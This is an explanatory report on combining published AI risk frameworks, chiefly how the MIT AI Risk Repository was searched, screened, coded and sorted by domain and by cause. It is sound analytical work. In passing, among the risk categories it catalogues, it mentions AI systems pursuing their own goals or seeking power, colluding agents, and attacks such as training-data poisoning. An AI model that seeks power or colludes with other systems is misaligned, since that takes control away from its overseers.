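# Syntheses of published AI risk frameworks: repositories, causal classification and their use

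## What is an AI risk framework, and why have people tried to combine them?

An AI risk framework is a published, structured list of the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. University researchers, AI companies, government bodies and at least one insurer have written such lists, usually to tell developers, auditors or regulators what to look out for. The lists overlap a great deal. They also use terms inconsistently, which is one reason several research groups have collected the lists, compared them and tried to fit their contents into a common scheme.

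One difficulty is that AI risk frameworks can use the same word for different risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) cites two works that use "privacy" for what it calls "very different risks". *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) defines privacy risk as loss or harm from personal information leaking through a machine-learning system. It explains that researchers have extracted training examples from finished models, so securing the training data no longer protects the people in it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses authoritarian governments that could use AI assistants to combine scattered records about their citizens and single out individuals.

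The remedies differ as well. A developer can guard against leakage with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model behaves almost identically whether or not any one person's data was included. This doesn't stop a government from using a model to track people, since a model that leaks no training data can still search phone records. A regulator who reads in a company's documents that it has "addressed privacy" therefore can't tell which problem it addressed.

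The contrast is slightly simplified here. Gabriel and colleagues discuss state surveillance in their chapter on malicious uses. Their privacy chapter starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", on which a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's medical team may see their history, but their co-workers may not. This notion of privacy is broader than the leakage that Tan and colleagues describe.

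Psychologists call this confusion the jingle-jangle problem, a name that goes back to Truman Lee Kelley's 1927 book on educational measurement. A *jingle* fallacy is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, as with privacy. A *jangle* fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. For instance, some tests of "emotional intelligence" merely measure personality or ordinary IQ.

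Jangle is also easy to find in AI risk frameworks. Tan and colleagues describe attackers who fool a model with doctored inputs, poison its training data, or steal the model itself, and call this "security risk". Gabriel and colleagues list the same attacks under "adversarial AI". Anyone who compared only the headings would count two risks and might conclude that each framework had omitted one.

### The basic terms

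In corporate risk management, "framework" often means a procedure for who checks what and when. Slattery and colleagues used a narrower sense, which is the one that matters when people compare lists of risks. They kept documents that classify risks and left out those that deal only with the process of assessing them. A *taxonomy* is a set of defined categories for sorting items. Many frameworks contain one, but the categories can be barely defined. Slattery and colleagues discarded one entry that read "Governance - Regulation" because its source never explained how regulation was a risk.

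A *repository* is a database of entries taken from many frameworks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the largest, the MIT AI Risk Repository (the Repository). The version published in 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, but the number of distinct risks must be a good deal lower. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, points out that equivalent concepts from different frameworks appear as separate entries, because the team copied each source's own categories and descriptions. The entries also mix broad categories, such as "Privacy risks", with sub-categories, such as leaking sensitive information.

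The paper behind the Repository is a *meta-review*, a review of existing frameworks and reviews. It pools their authors' judgements about which risks are worth writing down, whereas a medical meta-analysis pools measurements from experiments. The Repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is, so plagiarism and pandemics can appear as entries of equal weight.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a company trains a chatbot on documents that include people's home addresses and account details.

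- The *hazard* is the source of possible damage, here a model that has memorised those details.
- The *harm* is the damage itself, for instance identity theft.
- The *risk* is the possibility that such damage occurs. Slattery and colleagues take their wording, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association. Tan and colleagues use a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which combines an event's consequence with its likelihood; official definitions do not fully agree.
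- An *incident* is a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.
- A *mitigation* is an action meant to lower the likelihood or the severity of a risk. It can be technical, like the added noise described above, or organisational, like a rule about what staff may type into a chatbot.

The line between an incident and a risk is less clear than these definitions suggest. Samsung employees accidentally passed confidential material to OpenAI when they used its chatbot ChatGPT for help with coding. Whether that was a harm or only could have led to one depends on what the company lost. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a label for each case in its scheme for annotating incidents. According to Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, CSET uses "harm event"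 for actual harm and "harm issue" for harm that could reasonably have followed.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) divides risk assessment into identification, which pinpoints the hazards, and analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe the results would be. A framework that only lists risks helps with identification. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter say so explicitly and leave the assessment of the risks they list to future work.

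### Sorting by cause and sorting by domain

Tan and colleagues describe a property company that let an automated system buy houses during the COVID-19 pandemic based on a neural network's price forecasts. The forecasts were wrong, but the system was still able to buy more than 6,000 houses, and the company lost over 420 million dollars. They add that a competitor with human supervisors came out relatively unscathed.

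A person could classify this case by how, when and why it happened, for example as "unintended, after deployment, too little human control", or by the kind of damage that followed, as "financial loss". Slattery and colleagues call frameworks that classify by how, when and why *causal* frameworks, and those that classify by the kind of hazard or harm *domain* frameworks.

Their main example of a causal framework is a 2016 taxonomy of "pathways to dangerous AI" by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He classifies AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, the environment, or the system itself), which gives eight pathways. A person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose". The house-buying system is harder to classify because its owners made a mistake,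 but a pandemic had also upset the market it was forecasting, and Yampolskiy treats mistakes and the environment as separate causes.

The template for classifying risks by domain is a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It covers only language models and has six areas. "Malicious uses" covers people who set out to do harm with a model, and "misinformation harms" covers false or misleading output. The other four areas cover unfair or hateful output, leaks of private or sensitive information, harm that comes from the way people interact with chatbots, and damage to the economy, society and the environment. The fake-news writer fits best under malicious uses, and almost as well under misinformation harms.

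That near-tie exposes a flaw in the division. "Malicious uses" describes an intention, which is a cause, while the rest of the list mostly names kinds of damage. Slattery and colleagues started from this taxonomy when they built their own and kept a similar heading, "Malicious actors & misuse". They acknowledge that disinformation written with AI could go under that heading or under misinformation, and their coders had to pick whichever fitted best.

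The two ways of sorting risks meet different needs. A developer who wants to prevent a leak needs to know where in the process it arises, while a consumer protection agency starts from who gets hurt. Tan and colleagues tried to meet both needs by linking the two. Their "first-order" risks come from choices in designing and building a system, and their "second-order" risks come from the effects of its failures on the world. A team can drop a second-order risk from its list if its system is not vulnerable to the first-order risk behind it. The Repository instead classifies each risk under two schemes, because its causal categories were too broad to describe particular harms and no single scheme could fit everything.

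### How the lists multiplied

Of the 74 frameworks in the Repository, 69 (93%) appeared after 2020. Five date from 2020 or earlier, two from 2021, nine from 2022, 26 from 2023, 21 from 2024 and 11 from 2025. Nearly two thirds appeared in 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The drop in 2025 probably does not mean that people lost interest. Slattery and colleagues ran their systematic search of the databases in April 2024 and have since relied on recommendations from experts and the public, which is likely to catch fewer documents. The total of 74 is also a minimum because they excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, location or kind of risk.

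Some of the variety among these lists exists because they cover different technologies, and it would remain even if their authors agreed about everything. Of the documents, 27 never defined the type of AI they covered. Another 13 concerned large language models, 10 generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), 8 general-purpose AI, and 4 artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks.

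IAPP's *Naming the unseen*, an article for privacy professionals, describes readers left "more confused than confident" by the number of frameworks. Slattery and colleagues argue that a company that plans its safeguards around an incomplete list may overlook the risks missing from it. Governments also wanted their approaches to AI risk to work together, and in a 2022 roadmap the US-EU Trade and Technology Council called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for this.

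### Ways of combining them

Most reviews of AI risk before the Repository were narrative reviews, which cover the works their writers happen to know or judge important. A systematic review sets out its search terms, databases and rules for inclusion, so that others can check what it missed. Slattery and colleagues found few systematic reviews, and the ones they name each covered one kind of system. Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 review covered the ethics of generative AI, and a 2023 review by Scott McLean and colleagues covered AGI.

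The first version of the Repository came out in August 2024 with more than 700 risks. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT group behind it, called it "to our knowledge, the first attempt" to turn AI risk frameworks into a comprehensive public database, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance*. The claim needs its qualifiers because Yi Zeng and colleagues published AIR 2024 the same year. They extracted 314 risk types from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies and arranged them in four tiers. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, which describes AIR 2024, combines sources in a different way. It maps its own categories to laws and standards so that auditors can move from a named risk to a test.

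Some groups focus on making risk lists readable by software. IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by where they originate, such as training data or a model's output, and comes in a machine-readable format. *LITMUS* (2026) cites a related project, Risk Atlas Nexus, as a response to the "interoperability problem" created by the spread of frameworks. Golpayegani and colleagues built an ontology, a formal model of concepts and the relations between them, that organisations can use to record an AI system, its uses and its risks in the form the European Union's AI Act requires. They note that the Repository, though large, is a set of spreadsheets without such a formal structure.

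Other syntheses combine documents about how to address AI risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts proposed safeguards from 13 documents into four categories. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a joint project in which MIT and CSET mapped more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar texts to taxonomies of risk, sector and other features. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which includes the Repository, now links both collections with a tracker of reported incidents and a survey of experts on which risks matter most.

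*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) takes a cautious approach to combining three documents that many organisations must reconcile: the AI Act, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that pairs each requirement in one document with its nearest equivalent in another. But a law and a voluntary standard bind different parties and rest on different ideas of what a risk is, and a pairing that ignores this can fail without anyone noticing. The paper proposes keeping the three verdicts on a system's risk separate. The same objection applies to a shared database of risks, because sorting two entries into one category makes them easier to compare but also makes it easier to forget that they may mean different things.

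The usefulness of a combined list therefore depends on more than its size. It depends on whether other people would sort the entries as its makers did, and on which risks most frameworks include and which almost all leave out. It also depends on whether governments, companies and academics mean the same thing by "risk" and worry about the same ones. Since an entry carries no estimate of danger, it also matters which risks experts consider likely and severe, whether the risks that attract the most writing match the incidents that occur, and whether developers' tests of their models cover them. People who manage AI systems mainly need to know what safeguards have been proposed and whether cataloguing risks has made any system safer.

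## How was the MIT AI Risk Repository built?

Slattery and colleagues built the Repository through a literature review. They searched for published frameworks, copied out the risks from those that met their criteria, and adapted two existing taxonomies until the categories fit those risks. They call this a "rapid" systematic review, meaning they shortened some of the usual steps to get results sooner. They published the full account in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, though much of the work dates from 2024.

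The search returned 17,288 records. Reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945 of them, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 the team had added another 31 that experts and the public suggested, for a total of 74 frameworks.

### Searching for frameworks

Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. Registration discourages researchers from quietly changing their rules once they see what the rules produce. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. A record counted as a hit if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of these groups:

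- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review" or any word starting with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The search terms leave out "machine learning", "language model", "algorithm", "threat" and "danger". Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which the team later used as the basis of the Causal Taxonomy, does not have "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in its title. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, another framework in the Repository, has no term for AI in its title. A database search finds papers like these only if their abstracts or keywords contain the missing term.

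To catch what the databases missed, the team checked the reference lists of the included documents and looked through later works that cited those documents. They also sent their preliminary list to experts, including people who had written the included documents, and asked what was missing. Government and company reports are more likely to turn up this way, since academic databases often don't index them. But authors tend to recommend and cite work from their own circles, so a framework that none of them had heard of would probably be missed.

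### Screening with a machine-learning model

Reading all 17,288 abstracts would have taken the two reviewers a long time, so they used ASReview, an open-source program that orders records through active learning. Each reviewer first labeled a random set of records as relevant or irrelevant (264 in total across both reviewers). The program trains a model on those labels and shows the reviewer the remaining record it rates most likely to be relevant. After the reviewer labels that record, the program updates the model and repeats the process. If the model ranks records well, most of the relevant papers come up early and the reviewer can stop well before the end.

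When to stop is the hard part. The team followed a published procedure by Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), under which reviewers continue until all of four conditions hold:

1. The reviewers have found every "key paper", meaning a paper they knew in advance to be relevant.
2. They have screened at least twice as many records as they estimate to be relevant in the whole set.
3. They have screened more than 10% of the set.
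4. The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

A team that meets all these conditions is supposed to have found 95% of the relevant records. The repository team met every condition except the one about key papers. They had named four key papers, including McLean's review of AGI risks and Weidinger's taxonomy of language-model risks. They had found three of the four when they stopped, and the program had placed the other several thousand records further down the queue.

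Slattery and colleagues attributed this to a bug in the model and switched to another. The original model scored each word in a record by how often it appeared there and how rare it was elsewhere (TF-IDF), and used a simple statistical classifier, Naive Bayes, to estimate relevance from those scores. The replacement used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and fed the result to a small neural network. Both reviewers found the missing paper within the first two records the new model showed them.

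The cause may have been a bug, or the original model may have worked as designed. A model that only counts words will rank a relevant paper low if the paper uses unusual vocabulary, while a model that compares meanings will often rank it higher. The difference matters because a vocabulary problem would have affected other papers too, including ones that nobody had put on a list of key papers.

The condition that the last 50 records be irrelevant works only because the model puts the most promising records first. If 1% of the remaining records were relevant and the reviewer drew them at random, the chance of seeing 50 irrelevant ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%, so the reviewer would learn very little from such a run. In this case the reviewers had already seen 50 irrelevant records in a row while a key paper was still thousands of places away.

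The team screened with the new model until it too had produced 50 irrelevant records in a row. They then rechecked records they had labelled irrelevant for papers excluded by mistake, using the same stopping point. Even so, nobody read roughly 9,300 of the records, and the only direct test for relevant papers among them used a list of four papers.

The checks of agreement between reviewers were also small. The two reviewers first screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21. At the full-text stage, one person read all 91 documents and a colleague repeated the work for 10% of them, about nine, with perfect agreement.

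### Which documents the rules kept out

The team looked for documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks and left out those that only repeated someone else's. They also excluded book chapters, theses and commentaries, because pilot searches suggested that these would add a lot of screening but very few relevant results. They included only documents in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate others. They also excluded documents with a narrow subject, including those about a single tool such as the image generator DALL-E.

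Slattery and colleagues added two of the exclusions after registering the protocol. These remove documents about a single category of risk and documents that focus on the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. Slattery and colleagues disclose the change and explain that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. That seems reasonable for a database of broad lists, and nothing suggests that they were steering towards a particular result. But the late change weakens the protection that registration is meant to give, and the exclusions push the Repository towards generality.

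The Repository's criteria exclude works on a single kind of risk, however thorough they are. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues on whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, but it falls outside these criteria. So do whole literatures on biased hiring software and AI-assisted bioweapons. A category with few entries in the Repository is therefore one that general lists tend to skip, which matters to people looking for gaps because specialists may have written plenty about it.

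The English-only rule excludes less than one might expect from some countries. For example, the Repository includes the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee and a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, both available in English. But the rule excludes documents written only for domestic readers in other languages, and there is no way to know from an English search how many of these exist.

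The team doesn't seem to have applied its rules very strictly. One of the four key papers, by Steimers and Schneider, is called *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, which suggests the kind of paper the added exclusion was meant to remove. However, the full wording targets sources of risk "at a high level of abstraction", so the paper may have been specific enough to pass. Another included document comes from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and the only work by that body in the reference list is a summary report on a model that predicts credit risk. The team could not classify anything in the included document by cause. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), the team later added a framework of AI's harms to nonhuman animals and a review of malicious uses of generative AI. Each seems to cover one kind of risk.

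These are all reasonable to have in a database, and the animal framework covers harms that few other lists mention. But someone who repeated the review using only the written criteria would probably end up with a somewhat different set.

### Copying out the risks

Five team members extracted the risks. For each document, they entered the name, description and page number of every risk category and subcategory in a spreadsheet. They recorded each risk in the source's own terms, following a principle from grounded theory, a social research method that builds categories from the material itself. This lets users trace any entry back to its source and check whether the label is fair.

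Even when copying a document faithfully, the extractor has to decide how finely to divide it. A chapter on privacy with five sub-headings might become one entry or six. Zeng's AIR 2024 taxonomy has four tiers, but the Repository's spreadsheet has room for only two. The update that included AIR 2024 and twelve other documents added only about 300 entries in total, so the extractor can't have entered all 314 of AIR 2024's risk types separately.

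The number of entries per document varies a lot between updates. The original 43 documents produced 777 entries, or about 18 each. The nine added in April 2025 produced roughly 600, or about 67 each. Any statistic that counts entries therefore gives extra weight to frameworks that divide their subject into many narrow risks. The team also publishes the share of documents that mention each risk, which is a safer measure.

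The totals in the *Patterns* paper don't quite add up either. Of the 1,725 entries, the team coded 1,480, judged 136 too vague to code and discarded 87, which leaves 22 unexplained. Those 22 are 1.3% of the database, too few to shift any of the main results by much. The best count of usable entries in the Repository is 1,480.

Three people did the coding. Each risk was coded by only one of them, who discussed cases with the team "where relevant". In every update since the original release, one author has done both the extraction and the coding, flagging unclear cases for the others. The agreement figures above (21 of 23 articles, and all of the nine or so full texts) measure agreement on which documents to include. They do not measure whether two coders would put the same risk in the same category, which is harder to judge than whether a paper is about AI risk.

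### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team categorized the risks in its spreadsheet using best-fit framework synthesis, a compromise between two other methods. Grouping the entries by theme from scratch is slow, and different people tend to arrive at different groups. Fitting every entry into an existing taxonomy is quick but leaves no place for risks that its creators never considered. Carroll and colleagues developed best-fit framework synthesis in health research, where their 2011 example was a review of people's views about taking substances that might prevent disease.

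The procedure goes like this:

1. Pick the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Sort a sample of the entries into its categories.
3. Collect the entries that don't fit and look for common themes among them.
4. Rewrite definitions, add categories or rearrange the structure to make room for those themes.
5. Repeat with more entries until the categories stop changing.

For example, several frameworks include the risk that companies racing to release AI systems may cut corners on safety. Weidinger's taxonomy, the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy, had no good place for this risk. Slattery and colleagues report that risks from competition and governance failures were among the most common that did not fit, along with attacks on AI systems and failures of the systems themselves. The final Domain Taxonomy has subdomains for "Competitive dynamics" and "Governance failure", both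 in the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms.

The Causal Taxonomy came from the same process. Over three rounds, Yampolskiy's pathways became a scheme that classifies risks by who causes them, whether they are intended and when they arise.

The team chose both starting points partly for their high citation counts. When they picked Yampolskiy's taxonomy, it had 116 citations, the fifth most in their set. By November 2025 it had 138 but ranked seventeenth among the included documents, because newer papers had overtaken it. The team's other reasons, that it was simple, comprehensive and properly defined, have held up better than its citation rank.

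A known limitation of the method is that the starting taxonomy shapes the result. Slattery and colleagues call it a "lens" and acknowledge that it can separate the final categories from the perspectives of the original papers. Six of the Domain Taxonomy's seven domains come from Weidinger's six areas, some with a new name or a wider scope. The seventh, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", contains most of the remaining risks. It covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, systems that are unreliable, systems that nobody can interpret, and the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. An unreliable loan-scoring program and the mistreatment of a sentient AI, for example, have little in common except that neither fit Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks. In the first release, this domain held more entries than any other.

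The Repository's domains depend on the framework the team started from. The interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the team added to the Repository in December 2024, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If the team had started from that report, discrimination would probably have been a subdivision of a broader category, and a chart of the "most covered domains" would look quite different even with the same entries.

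To limit the effect, the coders followed the exact wording of each source and tried not to guess what its authors had meant. This guards against coders reading their favourite ideas into vague sentences, but not against distortion from the choice of categories. The best protection against that is that the database is free to copy, so anyone who dislikes the seven domains can sort the original entries another way.

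### Versions and updates

The team released the first version in August 2024 and has published three updates since. The counts in this table come from the original preprint, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) and the *Patterns* paper.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Total risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | over 1,000 |
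| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | over 1,600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 1,725 |

The project reports adding about 300, 600 and 200 entries in three updates, which would bring the total to nearly 1,900. The difference may come from loose rounding or from entries the team later removed.

The categories have changed little in that time. The first two versions had 23 subdomains, and the current one has 24 because the team added "Multi-agent risks", which covers problems that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion or cascading failures. The team also swapped the numbers of two subdomains. In the 2024 preprint, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project's current page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. Anyone who combines data from different versions should therefore match subdomains by name.

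At the end of 2024 the team said that it intended to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but it published only two that year. The *Patterns* paper describes a twice-yearly review of suggested documents. As of August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed no version later than December 2025. The group has also been working on other databases, including *AI Risk Mitigations*, which now holds more than 2,200 proposed safeguards. Its *About Us* page still gives the count from version 3.

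Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the design or analysis. They also declare that two of them work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. They say the Repository's future depends on continued institutional support, and promise to mark it clearly as a static archive if updates stop.

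### What the suggestions reveal

Between May 2024 and March 2025, people recommended 44 documents to the team, and 22 (50%) met the criteria. Between March and December 2025, people recommended 78, and 9 (12%) met the criteria.

There are several possible explanations for the 69 rejected documents. The Repository may already have found nearly everything there is to find. This would fit the fact that 31 extra frameworks have required only one new subdomain. The project's website has had more than 370,000 users, and a growing audience may be sending in more documents without checking the criteria. Researchers may also have moved from general lists to studies of particular systems, sectors or risks, which the rules exclude. Or the reviewers may have become stricter. The team keeps a public record of every inclusion and exclusion, so somebody could go through the rejected documents to find out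 which explanation is right.

One late addition is evidence against the collection being nearly complete. The repository did not include *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* until Version 4, in December 2025, although the British government had published this well-known discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

The same check works on the original search. Six of the thirteen documents in version 2 date from 2023 or earlier, before the team searched in April 2024. Some are reports from government bodies and policy institutes, which a search of academic databases could miss. The absence of *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI: A Systematic Account and Framework* is harder to explain. Its title contains a search term from each of the three groups and it appeared in an academic journal, so the search should have returned it. Either the screening model ranked it too low for anyone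 to see, or a reviewer rejected it under a rule that the team later relaxed.

A review of this size would normally miss a few papers. The gaps probably matter little for common risks, which dozens of frameworks repeat, but they matter more for rare risks, where a single extra document can double the number of entries.

### How other reviews did it

McLean and colleagues included 16 articles in their review of AGI risks. They accepted philosophical discussions and modelling studies, whereas the Repository takes only documents that offer a classification. Risto Uuk, who also co-authored the Repository, led a 2024 review of the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, meaning threats large enough to affect whole societies or economies. His team selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and derived 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them.

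Reviewers with 16 or 86 papers on one subject can build their categories from the papers' arguments and spend time on how a risk comes about. Slattery and colleagues gave up that depth for breadth, and their unit of analysis is an entry in someone else's list. A company checking whether it has overlooked a whole area of risk would do better with the Repository, but it would learn more about how an AI-driven financial crisis might unfold from a review like Uuk's.

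Some newer taxonomies are based on incidents instead of the literature. Li and colleagues (2025) built theirs from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and a 2024 report from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, used 135 incidents involving chatbots. These taxonomies can't include harms that haven't happened yet, but they don't depend on which risks other authors chose to list.

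The Repository's 74 frameworks now include both of these incident taxonomies and the reviews by McLean and Hagendorff. They also include three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two by Wirtz and colleagues. The same risk can therefore enter the database more than once, from the paper that proposed it, the same group's next paper, and a review that summarised them.

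## How is a risk sorted by who causes it, whether it is intended and when it arises?

The Repository's coders copied each risk into the database and gave it three labels: who or what causes the risk (entity), whether the outcome is expected (intent), and whether the risk arises before or after deployment (timing). Each label has three possible values, including "Other", which gives 27 combinations. For example, the risk that a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain is labelled Human, Intentional and Post-deployment.

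That case is easy to classify because one person deliberately does one thing with a finished product. Published frameworks often describe risks more vaguely, and some risks involve a long chain of people and software. How well the Causal Taxonomy works depends on its rules for these harder cases.

### From eight pathways to three labels

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, wanted to know how an AI system comes to be dangerous in the first place. (The workshop version of the paper dates from 2016, the year people usually cite.) He thought that the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely route. His eight pathways combine four causes with two points in time:

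| Cause of the danger | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| External: on purpose | Path A | Path B |
| External: by mistake | Path C | Path D |
| External: environment | Path E | Path F |
| Internal: independently | Path G | Path H |

The environment paths cover systems that become dangerous because of conditions outside their control. The "independently" paths cover systems that become dangerous by themselves, for instance by repeatedly improving their own abilities.

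In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Yampolskiy argued that the most dangerous AI is one that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, partly because such a design could include all the other kinds of safety problem. The table doesn't rank the paths. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that he wanted to cover every path that could lead to a dangerous system, whatever its likelihood or severity.

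Slattery and colleagues split this table's causes into two variables before coding with it, because "on purpose" covers both where the danger comes from and whether anybody meant it. Their trial version had a Cause variable (internal, external, both or unclear) and an Intent variable (intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear). It also added "both" and "unclear" to the two timings. They then revised it three times.

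In the first round, three team members coded a set of risks and found "cause" far too broad, since a risk's intent and timing also seem to be part of its cause. They had been using the variable to record who was acting, so they renamed it "Actor" and changed its values to AI, Human, Other and Ambiguous. "Other" covered causes that were clear but neither human nor AI, such as aliens, which one framework mentions. They replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous" because coders could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional". They also moved "environmental" from Intent to Actor because they had only used it when nobody was acting.

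Two researchers coded more risks in the second round and decided that three values per label were enough, since most clearly described risks fitted one of two main values and the rest could go under "Other". This was simpler, but it lost some of the previous round's distinctions, because "both", "ambiguous", "environmental" and "aliens" were all merged into "Other".

The third round was a review by four experts and potential users. One objected that "Actor" treats tools as agents, since people use guns to kill people but a gun isn't an actor, so the team changed the name to "Entity". Another suggested recording severity and probability because policymakers care about them, but the team left that for future work. The reviewers also prompted a better definition of intent, as the trial version had more or less defined an intentional risk as one that comes from intentional action.

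The revisions changed what is classified as well as the names. Yampolskiy classified AI systems by how they became dangerous, whereas the Repository classifies risks. When someone uses a language model to write fake news, the model may be working as its developers designed it, and it has not changed since its release. It is therefore much more natural to say that the risk arose after deployment than that the model "became dangerous" then.

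The other change is that harm caused by an AI system can now be classified as intentional. In the trial version, Slattery and colleagues translated "independently" as internal and *unintentional*, presumably because no human had intended the result. Under the final definition, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to an AI system. The coders labelled about half of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals as both AI and Intentional. This sensibly separates a system that seeks power from one that malfunctions, but it requires treating an AI system as something that can expect an outcome, which some people would dispute.

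### What each label means

The final definitions, lightly reworded, are:

| Label | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
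| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The source doesn't make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk arises before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk arises once the trained AI is in use |
| | Other | The source doesn't give a clear time |

Every entry gets exactly one value for each label. If a risk fits several values, for example because it arises both before and after deployment, the coder chooses "Other".

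As with the domains, coders classify a risk by how the source presents it, not by their own view of its cause. The same harm can therefore be coded differently, as examples from the team's trial version show. If an author writes that developers could deliberately design an AI to be biased, the intent is Intentional. If the author writes that an AI trained on incomplete data may accidentally be biased, it is Unintentional. If the author writes only that an AI may have unfair bias, the trial version coded the intent as "both", which is now "Other".

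The rule also means that the labels describe only what authors wrote about causes, and an author who mentions a risk in half a sentence may not have considered its cause.

Yampolskiy hadn't defined "deployment", so the team took it to mean the stage at which end users, not only the developers, are using a product. An internal trial by the engineers who built a system therefore comes before deployment.

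Read literally, the definition of intent covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even an unwanted one. A company that runs a data centre knows that its electricity use will cause emissions, so by this definition the emissions are intentional. Yet the coders labelled 67% of the entries on environmental harm as Unintentional and only 10% as Intentional. They may have been following the wording of their sources, or they may have used the everyday meaning of "intentional", which excludes side effects that people regret. A new coder who applied the definition literally would produce quite different labels.

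### Coding some risks in full

The table gives all three labels for five risks. Slattery and colleagues discuss the fake-news writer as a complete case under Yampolskiy's scheme. For the toolchain, privacy and energy examples, they give only the label marked with an asterisk. The rest of the table comes from applying their definitions.

| Risk | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
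| An AI system develops biases because its training data were incomplete | AI | Unintentional | Pre- or post-deployment |
| The complex software toolchain behind a language model could expose the model to threats | Other* | Other | Pre-deployment |
| An AI system could infringe people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws | AI | Other* | Post-deployment |
| Generative models need a lot of electricity, cooling water and rare metals | Other | Other | Other* |

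The toolchain is the set of programs and code libraries that developers use to build a model. The entity is "Other" because either a person or an AI system could exploit a weakness in the toolchain. The intent is also "Other" because it is unclear from the sentence whether the threat is an attack or a bug. The timing seems to be pre-deployment because developers use these tools before release, though an attacker might wait until after release to exploit a weakness.

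The privacy example is "Other" for intent because the infringement could be deliberate or accidental. The energy example is "Other" for timing because training a model and running it both use resources. Its entity is less clear, because "AI" fits the definition badly when a model doesn't decide to use electricity, and the sentence mentions no human decision. Even so, the coders chose AI for 46% of the entries on environmental harm and Human for 29%.

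The bias example is probably the hardest of the five to classify. When explaining the entity label, Slattery and colleagues give "choosing poor training data" as an example of a human cause. When explaining intent, they describe an AI system that inadvertently develops biases because its data were incomplete. Both describe the same chain of events, so the entity label depends on which description an author wrote. The timing is also ambiguous, because the gap in the data exists before deployment but a bank's customer isn't wrongly refused a loan until afterwards.

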